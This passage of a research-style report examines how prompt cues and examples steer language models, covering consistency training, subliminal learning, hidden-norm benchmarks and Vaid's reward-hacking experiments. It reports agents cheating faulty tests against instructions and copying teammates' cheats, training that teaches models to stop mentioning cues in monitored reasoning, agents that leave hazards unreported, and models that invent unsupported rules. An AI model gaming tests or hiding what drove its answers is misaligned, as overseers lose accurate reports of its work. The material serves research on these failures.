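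### Reducing a cue's influence without hiding it

If a cue distorts answers, a developer can train the model to ignore it. Chua and colleagues proposed bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers a question without a cue. The developer then adds a cue to the question and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer. BCT doesn't require knowing the right answer.

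The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way with only one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer. The effect of that cue fell from 23 points to 3. The training never included cues in examples, but their effects fell too, from 52 to 21 points for black squares and from 36 to 10 for wrong labels. Part of this drop came from the extra training alone. When the researchers trained a copy on ordinary prompts without cues, the effect of the squares fell to 34 points and that of wrong labels to 28.

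A serious drawback of BCT is that it also rewards the model for not mentioning the cue, because the reasoning it trains on was written without one. A model could learn to keep following cues but stop mentioning them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) tested for this and proposed an alternative called RMCT.

RMCT tries to equalise how often the model picks the hinted option with and without the cue, and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. If p is the share of answers that pick the hinted option when the cue is present, and p_ref is the share when it is absent, each response to the version with the cue earns

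reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response picks the hinted option and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that p is 40% and p_ref is 5%. A response that picks the hinted option earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the hinted option less common until the two rates match. A response that mentions the cue earns the same reward as one that doesn't, provided they pick the same option.

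Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with one cue, an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models on very hard questions with that cue and five others, including black squares and wrong labels. On average across the five new cues, both methods reduced switching by about the same amount in Llama, but only RMCT reduced it in GPT-OSS.

Their effects on openness differed more. BCT made both models substantially less likely to mention the cue after a switch, both for the training cue and, on average, for the new ones. RMCT caused no significant drop for any new cue, and GPT-OSS mentioned the black squares more often than before. But RMCT made GPT-OSS less likely to mention the training cue.

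Chance could also explain some of the drop under BCT. The questions were so hard that models sometimes switched answers at random, and there is no reason to mention the cue when it didn't cause the switch. If training removes switches that the cue caused, random switches make up more of the remainder, so the acknowledgement rate can fall even if the reasoning mentions every cue that caused a switch. But RMCT reduced switching in Llama just as much without a similar drop, so chance can't explain the whole difference. RMCT seems the better choice when someone will monitor the reasoning, though the evidence comes from only two fairly small models.

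### Patterns outside the task

In all these tests, the cue points to the answer the model has to give. A deployed agent also comes across regularities that its task doesn't require it to notice. Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Task*, a study from November 2026, tested whether agents pick these up. Each agent controlled a robot in a simulated house and handled 24 ordinary requests, such as finding the owner's keys. Every house contained four patterns that nobody mentioned:

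- a shortcut to the right room, such as an arrow on the floor that usually pointed there
- a clue to the owner's interests, such as Harry Potter items in several rooms
- a growing hazard, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip
- a decoy that changed at random, such as a wandering cat.

The researchers ran every house again with the patterns switched off. The difference in how often the agent went straight to the right room shows how much it used the shortcut, whether or not it mentioned the shortcut. In another round, they added a sentence to the first request asking the agent to report any pattern or anything unusual.

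| Agent | Gain from shortcut | Stated shortcut | Stated shortcut when asked for patterns | Claimed false patterns | Claimed false patterns when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 points | 7% | 53% | 27% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 points | 67% | 93% | 67% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 points | 33% | 80% | 33% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 points | 13% | 20% | 60% | 71% |

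Each percentage is a share of about 15 episodes. "Stated" means the agent described the pattern anywhere in its writing, including its reasoning. Without the extra sentence, no agent told the owner about the shortcut. GPT-6.1 Sol benefited from the shortcut almost as much as Gemini 4 Argon did but described it in only one of 15 episodes.

Agents also said almost nothing about the hazard, and warned the owner in only one of 60 episodes. Yet when the researchers showed them pictures of the hazard in order, with no task to do, every agent recognised that it was growing. Forgetting doesn't explain the omissions either. After the episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol picked out 84% of the real patterns from a checklist but had included only 2% of them in a handoff note. The agents seem to have paid attention mainly to whatever helped with the current request.

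Asking agents for patterns made them report more real ones, but also more that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed a false pattern in 79% of the houses where the patterns were turned off, up from 33% when it wasn't asked. A developer who asks a model what patterns it sees in a set of examples may face the same trade-off.

An agent can use a shortcut without having learned a pattern. For example, it might follow an arrow on the floor because arrows usually point somewhere useful. Two of the five shortcuts had no visible marker and required the agent to connect several requests, but the table gives gains averaged over all five. Failing to mention a cue isn't always a fault. Rahman and colleagues think a good agent should use its owner's interests without announcing them, and Gemini 4 Argon did this. When the clues were present, its advice on everyday questions reflected the owner's interests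 far more often, though it never named them while handling requests.

### Signals with nothing to point to

Some prompts influence a model through many choices that are each too small to notice. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B a list of ten animals and asked whether its favourite number was 5 or 7. They used 12,000 random lists to estimate how much each animal in each position changed the log odds of the answer. A list's total effect was roughly the sum of these small effects, much as evidence from examples adds up in the Bayesian account.

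The researchers combined animals that each shifted the answer in the same direction, which made the answer 7 with a probability of 99.3%, or 5 with the same probability. Animal lists also changed Claude Sonnet 5's answer to "Are you conscious?" from no to yes in essentially all of 100 samples. In other models, the choice of paraphrases or typing errors could change answers. Such effects would mostly cancel out in an ordinary set of examples. The gap between the strongest lists in each direction was about ten times the standard deviation among random lists. When the effects do add up, a model would have no single cue to acknowledge.

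Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, takes this to an extreme, but it happens in training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
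4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers "cat".

The numbers have no meaningful connection to cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) says the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model. It explains that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of queries.

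Other researchers have confirmed the basic effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that some models don't show it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) produced it in eight new fine-tuning tasks.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In their tests on open models, it appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. With Qwen's default prompt,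 only 0.9% did. The original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models, but it is unclear whether the same limits apply there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Subliminal learning changes a model's weights, so the same numbers may have no effect as examples in a prompt. *Beyond Owls* (2026) offers an indirect comparison, in which a student learned subliminally to imitate a small random neural network that turns four integers into four others. A model given up to 128 labelled examples of this mapping in its prompt did worse than the student, and worse than always guessing the average output. But the prompt contained examples of the task itself rather than the teacher's unrelated data, so the comparison shows only that training can convey something that a prompt of this length doesn't. For someone building an example pool, subliminal learning matters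 mainly if they later fine-tune a model on the pool. If a related model with an unwanted trait wrote the examples, checking their text for unwanted content would then not be enough.

### Why a model might not mention a cue

A chain of thought is a summary, so it could leave out a cue for lack of space. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested this by sampling many responses to the same question. If cues are omitted by chance, some of the responses should mention them. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the small Gemma 3 model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, though a 13% chance of a mention in each response would be enough to produce that result. When the cue was black squares in the examples, three small models almost never mentioned it. Drawing more samples hardly helped with those models, but it helped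 somewhat with Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model.

Even when the reasoning doesn't mention a cue, it can still carry the cue's effect. Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by mixing questions and reasoning from different runs. Let x be the question without the cue and c the reasoning it produces, and let x_h and c_h be the question and reasoning with the cue. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over questions

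direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the cue is added but the old reasoning is kept, and the indirect effect is the change when the cue is left out but the reasoning it produced is supplied. For black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect in the small models. The squares apparently led these models to write a different argument, which then changed the answer. The reasoning was therefore more than an excuse added afterwards, but a reader couldn't tell from it why the model argued that way.

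The judge model in this study missed about two-thirds of the mentions of the cue. The mediation results are also averages, so they don't show which route any single answer took. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a model's failure to mention a cue as proof that the written reasoning played no part, let alone that the model was trying to deceive anyone. If a controlled comparison has shown that the cue changed the answer, the omission means that someone monitoring the reasoning would have missed the cause. Without such a comparison, the omission doesn't show whether the cue had an effect.

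The charity already has a comparison of this kind. When it edited the referrals out of its sample answers, 30 test answers lost their referral. If the assistant writes out its reasoning, the charity can read what it wrote before each of those 30 referrals. Suppose the reasoning mentions the sample answers in only six cases. The sample answers also affected the other 24, since those referrals disappeared when the sample answers changed, so reading the logs would find only about a fifth of the cases.

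## Learning an unstated norm by watching others

Even if the charity proves that its sample answers cause extra referrals, the assistant can't tell whether the charity requires referrals or whether the employee who wrote the answers just had a habit of adding them. Similarly, a new employee who notices that every colleague ends emails with "Kind regards" can't tell from the emails alone whether a different ending would bother anyone.

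### Habits, rules and reactions

A regularity is what people in a setting usually do, and a norm is what they have to do. The two look the same until someone deviates. People then tend to ignore a broken habit but react to a broken norm. This reaction is called a sanction, and it can be as mild as a frown or as severe as prison. Praise for following a norm is also a sanction.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, define norms by these reactions. Conventions, in their account, are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. The more precedents people remember for an option, the more likely they are to choose it. A behaviour is a norm when, by a convention that holds even among strangers, people encourage it with approval or discourage its opposite with disapproval. These sanctions also inform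 onlookers. Someone who complains to a friend about the prime minister's conduct doesn't punish the prime minister, but the friend learns what people expect of anyone in that office.

A bystander's reaction can reveal a lot about whether people are following a rule or only a habit. Suppose twenty people leave a building by the left door. If a rule requires this, 99% of people use that door, and if it is only a habit, 90% do. Then someone leaves by another door. A bystander objects 80% of the time if this breaks a rule, but only 2% of the time if it doesn't.

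| Observation | Probability under a rule | Probability under a habit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty people use the left door | 0.818 | 0.122 | 6.7 to 1 for a rule |
| One person uses another door and a bystander objects | 0.008 | 0.002 | 4 to 1 for a rule |
| One person uses another door and nobody objects | 0.002 | 0.098 | 49 to 1 for a habit |

The bystander's reaction makes a difference of almost 200 to 1, far more than the twenty people who used the left door. The bystander's silence is also informative, but only if someone has done something different.

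Behaviour can be good evidence of a norm even when nobody reacts to it, if the norm makes people do something they would otherwise avoid. If everyone walks around an empty patch of floor, a rule against crossing it explains the detour better than convenience does. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes artificial agents that learn this way. Each agent assumes that the others know the norms and plan sensibly within them. It calculates how probable the others' actions would be under each possible norm, then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Such methods have to allow for occasional violations, which *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) also addressed.

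### Norms that people can't put into words

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people can't state precisely. People who share a culture still mostly agree on whether a given action fits an implicit norm, such as the one for how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

The theory treats the human mind as something like a language model. An explicit norm is stored in memory and affects behaviour when the person recalls it, much as an instruction works when it is in the prompt. A lot of repetition stores an implicit norm in the equivalent of the model's weights, so it affects behaviour without being recalled. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people usually follow the implicit norm when the two conflict. They also think remembered examples remain useful because they can cover rare exceptions and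 patterns that depend heavily on context.

An unstated norm isn't always implicit in this sense. The charity hasn't stated its referral rule, but could do so in one short sentence. A sympathetic tone is closer to an implicit norm, because the staff might agree on which replies have it and still struggle to write a rule for it. Examples are more useful for the tone than for the referral rule, since the charity has no good instruction to write instead.

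Another conjecture in the theory is that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), notes that this requires newcomers to understand which actions are sanctions. Ignoring someone, for example, can be a punishment or an accident.

### Testing with norms nobody knows

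Language models don't always separate what is usual from what is desirable in their own answers. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked models for the average value of something, its ideal value and a sample value. The sample values often deviated from the average towards the ideal. More recent studies test whether models can tell norms from habits in the behaviour of others.

Such a test needs norms that the language model doesn't already know. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) illustrates the problem with human participants, who watched others' behaviour and judged which norms applied. The best Bayesian model's predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.94, but many participants were certain that a norm existed before they had seen anyone act. The researchers recommended repeating the experiment in a more alien environment.

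*NormAct* (2026) deliberately uses familiar norms. Its 550 scenarios test whether a model planning an everyday task follows a norm without a cue, with a broad hint, or only with explicit guidance. They measure whether a model applies norms it already knows, but not whether it can learn a new one. Two other studies from 2026 tested learning by using arbitrary norms.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

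In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a newcomer to a debate with two established agents that followed a hidden writing norm. The newcomer was Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters, and the other two ran on GPT-5 nano. They discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. If its last message followed the norm, the newcomer could read the other agents' answers and reasoning, which helped it choose the right option. If not, they replied "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the questions went on.

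Each debate had one of 48 norms. Some required a particular symbol, a greeting or fewer than 30 words. Others required invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message or "plok" instead of "therefore". No model could have known from its training that a group would enforce these rules.

The simplest newcomer had only a memory, which added transcripts of the last ten debates to its system prompt. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The same approach failed with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that remembering past interactions isn't enough and that a newcomer needs a separate component to infer norms.

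There may also be simpler reasons for the failure. The newcomer's prompt included an instruction to restart the conversation if others avoided discussion, but no mention of a hidden rule, so the newcomer may not have recognised "No response." as a sanction. The memory also contained the newcomer's own rejected messages. In the Bayesian account, these examples of how the newcomer normally writes make another message in the same style more likely.

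An older experiment supports this second explanation. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), models saw a record of their past answers and the rewards they had received. They learned well when the record included only successes, but not when it also included failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that the benefit of negative examples in a prompt depends on how well the model already reasons and follows instructions. Giving the newcomer a memory of only the other agents' messages would show how much its own failures had held it back.

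### Four ways to infer the rule

Wynn and colleagues then tested four versions of a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's draft before the other agents see it.

| Module | Evidence it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | The established agents' conversations | Edits the draft to match their patterns, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | The established agents' conversations | Writes down the rule, then edits the draft to follow it |
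| Contrastive | Those conversations and the newcomer's rejected messages | Looks for the difference, checks its earlier guess against both sets, then edits |
| Theory of Mind | Both sets of messages and its own past guesses | Estimates what each agent believes the norm is and whether it enforces it, then forms a new guess and edits |

The modules helped a lot, but the results depended on the model. Messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the best module, at 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 but only 11.9% with GPT-5 nano and 5.9% with Qwen3, probably because a wrong rule in the first step leads to a wrong edit in the second. This fits the earlier finding that models can often apply a rule better than they can state it.

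The type of norm also mattered:

| Type of norm | Example | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Small local edit | Include a check mark | 60.8% |
| Invented word in a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Minimum count | Use "result" at least twice | 41.8% |
| Control of the whole message | Write fewer than 30 words | 31.7% |
| Replacing a word | Write "plok" for "therefore" | 30.1% |
| Exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17.2% |

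These rates don't separate failing to infer the norm from failing to follow it. A model that understands it must use "true" exactly twice may still miscount, and the experiment didn't measure how often the modules succeeded when told the norm. Some differences also have little to do with inference. Direct Edit with Qwen3 followed the "gramblix" rule 62.0% of the time but an identical rule about "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

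The modules' prompts also ruled out some correct answers. The Theory of Mind prompt excluded differences in length as the norm, although several of the 48 norms were about length. The Contrastive module's editing prompt allowed only plain text with no special characters, which conflicts with norms that require a symbol or emoji. Comparisons between modules are therefore less reliable than the general finding that norm-following varied widely.

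### Copying habits along with the norm

In the next experiment, the established agents also had individual habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one agent also added stars and another used the invented word "velmish". A newcomer that had learned the norm would need to include only the lightning bolt.

Copying the unnecessary habits as well is called over-imitation, a term from research on children. Wynn and colleagues found that models that followed the norm more often generally over-imitated more too. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, over-imitated somewhat less.

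The modules' written rules had the same problem. In the lightning-bolt case, the Theory of Mind module's rules included the right symbol but also required stars, "side" and "velmish", and gave each a purpose, such as lightning bolts to mark paragraphs and stars to mark secondary points in lists. In another debate, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module's rule required "velmish" in every message and left out the star.

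Over-imitation isn't necessarily a mistake when the extra habits have no downside. A newcomer that copies everything gets into the debate, so it has no reason to find out which part was necessary. It also gets no evidence about this, because it never sends a message with the lightning bolt but without the star. Direct Edit was told to match the patterns in the conversations, so its copying is weaker evidence of confusion than the other modules' attempts to identify the rule.

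Wynn and colleagues therefore made imitation a disadvantage. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a 14-line sonnet or a timeline of at least six historical events. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. A selective imitator would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but norm-following and accuracy on the questions fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4, the best model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half.

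The researchers contrast this with preschool children, who copy fewer irrelevant actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. They conclude that the models imitate without working out what the group enforces. The evidence that the models kept copying is partly indirect, since it relies on falling scores, and the habits in this test were more elaborate and conspicuous than the earlier ones. Still, a model could join the debate only by following the norm, so a model that understood the norm should have given up the sonnet first.

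### NormGym

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a benchmark for learning hidden norms, made sanctions much easier to recognise and tested how well a model does when it is told the norm. The newcomer moves around a simulated café, seen from above as a grid, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Every café has one of 50 arbitrary norms, which fall into four groups:

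- access, such as never leaving by the left door
- procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag
- allocation, such as using a different exit for each shirt colour.

Agents can break the norm. When one does, a red X appears beside it for one turn, and the prompt explains what the mark means. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and earns 10 for reaching a goal. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe.

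The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, it chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. Its final guess is then fixed, and it faces new tasks in the café and in a place it hasn't seen, such as a bank or library. In these tests, the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't pass by luck. "Joint success" means reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

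| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best score of any model, and most of what it learned in the café also worked elsewhere. The other three small open models scored at most 1.3%. The human figure shows that the tasks are solvable, but it doesn't represent a typical person's performance. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, an average of four people per norm, and Li and colleagues counted only the best result for each norm.

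When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success in the café rose by 46.7 points to 90.7%, so most of its failures without this information came from not inferring the norm. In the remaining 9.3% of episodes, it still broke the norm or missed a goal, which shows how often it failed at the task itself. They ran this control only with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5 also reached nearly all of its goals, so it too could do the basic task.

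Penalizing an agent that doesn't understand the norm can make it wait instead of pursuing its goals. The researchers trained simple neural networks from scratch on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties, one type of network reached every goal in the café but had a joint success rate of only 6.7%. With penalties for violations and collisions, it spent more than half of its test steps waiting and reached 10.7% of its goals, and joint success rose only to 8.0%.

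### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues also measured when the models' guesses about the norm improved, using another model to rate each guess's accuracy against the true norm. Guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw someone else's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking the norm. Human participants said they learned either mainly by watching others or from both others' experience and their own.

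In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that it must not move within six squares of anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Other agents made 173 such moves over the next 56 steps without a penalty, but the model kept its belief until it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

The design of the benchmark probably explains part of this difference. The newcomer's written memory covered its ten most recent steps, marked any sanctions it received on them, and kept up to five older steps on which it was sanctioned. Other agents' sanctions appeared only as a red X in the picture for that turn, and the memory didn't record them unless the model mentioned them in its reasoning. The memory would also have held only about 30 of those 173 moves at a time. Even so, 30 unpunished moves should have been enough to make the model less confident in its rule. Recording everyone's sanctions in the same way would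 test more fairly whether models learn less from others.

Training didn't remove the difference. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. Practice at judging whether another agent's move broke a norm raised its accuracy on that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but joint success in the café stayed at 0%. Practising both judging and making moves raised joint success to 13.7%. The trained model still barely changed its guesses when it saw other agents act or receive sanctions, and it seldom used its skill at judging moves to learn a new norm in the café.

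### An irrelevant habit that everyone shares

NormGym also tested whether a strong model mistakes a shared habit for the norm. Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score, then gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as using the same exit or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never identified the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. On one of them, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way.

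This looks much better than the debate results, but the two tests measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted copied habits, while Li and colleagues measured whether the newcomer reached its goals without breaking the real norm. A newcomer that copied the pauses would arrive a little later but could still get full marks. The test also used only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, and that model is far stronger than the ones in the debate study.

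Even strong models add rules in their written guesses. Li and colleagues split the final guesses into separate rules and classified them. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43% were unsupported additions, and 29% repeated general instructions such as avoiding collisions. In one café, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left but also invented an exit route and areas to keep clear. A guess that contains the real norm and four extra rules can still produce good behaviour if the extra rules don't interfere. But in a tenants' assistant, an extra rule could add an unnecessary referral to every reply.

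### What this means for a few-shot prompt

A fixed few-shot prompt usually contains only approved responses. This resembles watching others comply, the kind of evidence that changed the models' guesses least in NormGym. But the newcomers in NormGym had to work out a rule from scattered movements, whereas a few-shot prompt gives the model complete texts to continue. Direct Edit is a closer comparison because it gave a model approved texts and told it to match them. On average, it followed the norm more often than the other modules, but it also copied irrelevant habits. A model given a few-shot prompt will therefore probably pick up the norm, but also everything else the examples have in common.

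A newcomer sees whatever people happen to do, while a model sees examples that the prompt's author chose. Deliberately chosen examples are stronger evidence of a rule, as in the number game. But accidental patterns in them are also more misleading, because a model that treats the examples as deliberately chosen is more likely to follow patterns the author didn't intend.

The charity can show that a feature is optional without including any sanctions. If it adds an approved answer of 90 words, the assistant has evidence that answers don't have to stay under 40. The "sublet" answer is similar evidence that referrals are optional. A response in the prompt has presumably been approved, so these examples work like the person who used another door without anyone objecting. The charity should therefore vary every feature that it doesn't require, preferably in more than one example.

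Approved answers can't show as clearly that a feature is required, and another answer with a referral adds little. The charity could include a rejected draft that lacks only the referral, with a note explaining the rejection. The note matters because the newcomer could tell from "No response." that something was wrong, but not what. For a rule this simple, an instruction is easier to write and leaves less to infer. A rejected draft is more useful for the sympathetic tone, because the staff can recognise a cold reply but can't write a rule that would prevent one.

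## When examples show a stated rule being broken

Suppose the housing charity adds the rule "Never advise a tenant to withhold rent" to its prompt, but one of the sample answers, copied from an old file, advises a tenant to withhold rent. The newcomers in the café and the debate had to infer an unstated rule, whereas here the model is given a stated rule and an apparently approved answer that breaks it.

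The example could lead the assistant to break the rule for two reasons. The assistant might infer permission, since someone chose to show this answer and so may not mind the rule being broken. Or it might learn a method it wouldn't otherwise have thought of. If permission matters, signs of approval should encourage rule-breaking even without an example, and signs of disapproval should discourage it. If only the method matters, the assistant should copy a working example whether or not anyone approves of it. The method can't matter much in the charity's case, because any model can already write a sentence telling someone to stop paying rent. Both explanations are plausible in programming, where most of the evidence comes from.

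### A record of teammates' work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to alter or get around the tests, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by forbidden means. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

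Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Before submitting, an agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

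This contrast probably overstates the effect. A cheat could appear in the file only if a teammate had already cheated, which was more likely on problems that tempted every agent. A later experiment avoided this by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

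The first cheat had by far the largest effect. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra, two more cheats raised the log odds by less than a quarter as much as the first did. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, they would have raised the log odds by nearly three-quarters as much. One example may be enough to show that a cheat works and gets accepted.

### Permission or method?

In the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Results from three of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna help separate the effect of acceptance from the effect of seeing a cheat:

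| | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Acceptance mentioned | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The 44% supports the permission explanation, because those agents had read the sentence about acceptance but hadn't seen anyone cheat. The 64% shows that agents also copy without any sign of official approval. They may have copied because seeing the cheat gave them a method, but it also showed them what their teammates did.

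The two effects combine much like independent pieces of evidence in the Bayesian account. Seeing a cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 29 without a mention of acceptance and by about 34 with one. Mentioning acceptance multiplied the odds by about 13 when agents saw no cheat and by 15 when they saw one. These ratios are rough because the experiments differed in other ways. In another experiment without labels, one cheater in the file led 76% of agents to cheat.

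To test the effect of the method alone, Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying who had written it. Cheating rose only from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. But attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference, which the permission explanation doesn't predict. The code may have been unconvincing, since in a separate test 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by other agents, while only 11 of 84 copied the experimenters' cheats.

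Changing only the label on a cheat gives clearer evidence that models copy cheats because they treat them as permitted. The odds of copying were 22 times higher for a cheat labelled "accepted" than for one that was labelled rejected, had its acceptance reversed, or had no label. Adding one line about an audit that reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

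Even so, most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Vaid considers this consistent with the method explanation, since the cheat still showed how to pass. Agents may also have thought the label was a mistake, because they could run the visible tests and see that the cheat passed them. Neither explanation fits another result, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the file was empty. These agents saw no cheat, but the failures showed that honest work wouldn't pass.

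Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning as a reason to copy. Such reasoning can leave out what caused an answer, so Vaid also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe measures a chosen direction in the model's activations and was meant to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told cheating was allowed, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the effect of the label is uncertain. The probe might also respond to anything about cheating, not only to permission.

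### Why a "rejected" label may not be enough

An AI reviewer that read the code did much better than the automatic check, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected".

Part of the problem may be that a bad example stays in the prompt even when it is labeled as bad. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan gave each model a record of a failed tool call (a command sent to another program) followed by the error message. The probability that a model would repeat the failed call, out of four possible actions, rose from 6% to 54%. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that 83% of the effect came from the presence of the call itself.

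Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. These models are tiny by current standards, and they repeated exact text, whereas the agents that cheated in Vaid's first experiment all wrote their own code. The result is only weak evidence about larger models, but it suggests replacing a rejected example with a description of the mistake where possible. Vaid also proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file stops them from spreading.

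Warnings can fail in training too. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), models fine-tuned on insecure code marked "do not use" produced insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% for models that had neither kind of training. If the charity later fine-tunes a model on its example pool, labeling the bad answers may do little to stop the model from imitating them.

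### What reduced copying

A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had not been approved. When a team chat appeared next to an unlabelled record, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But after a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label.

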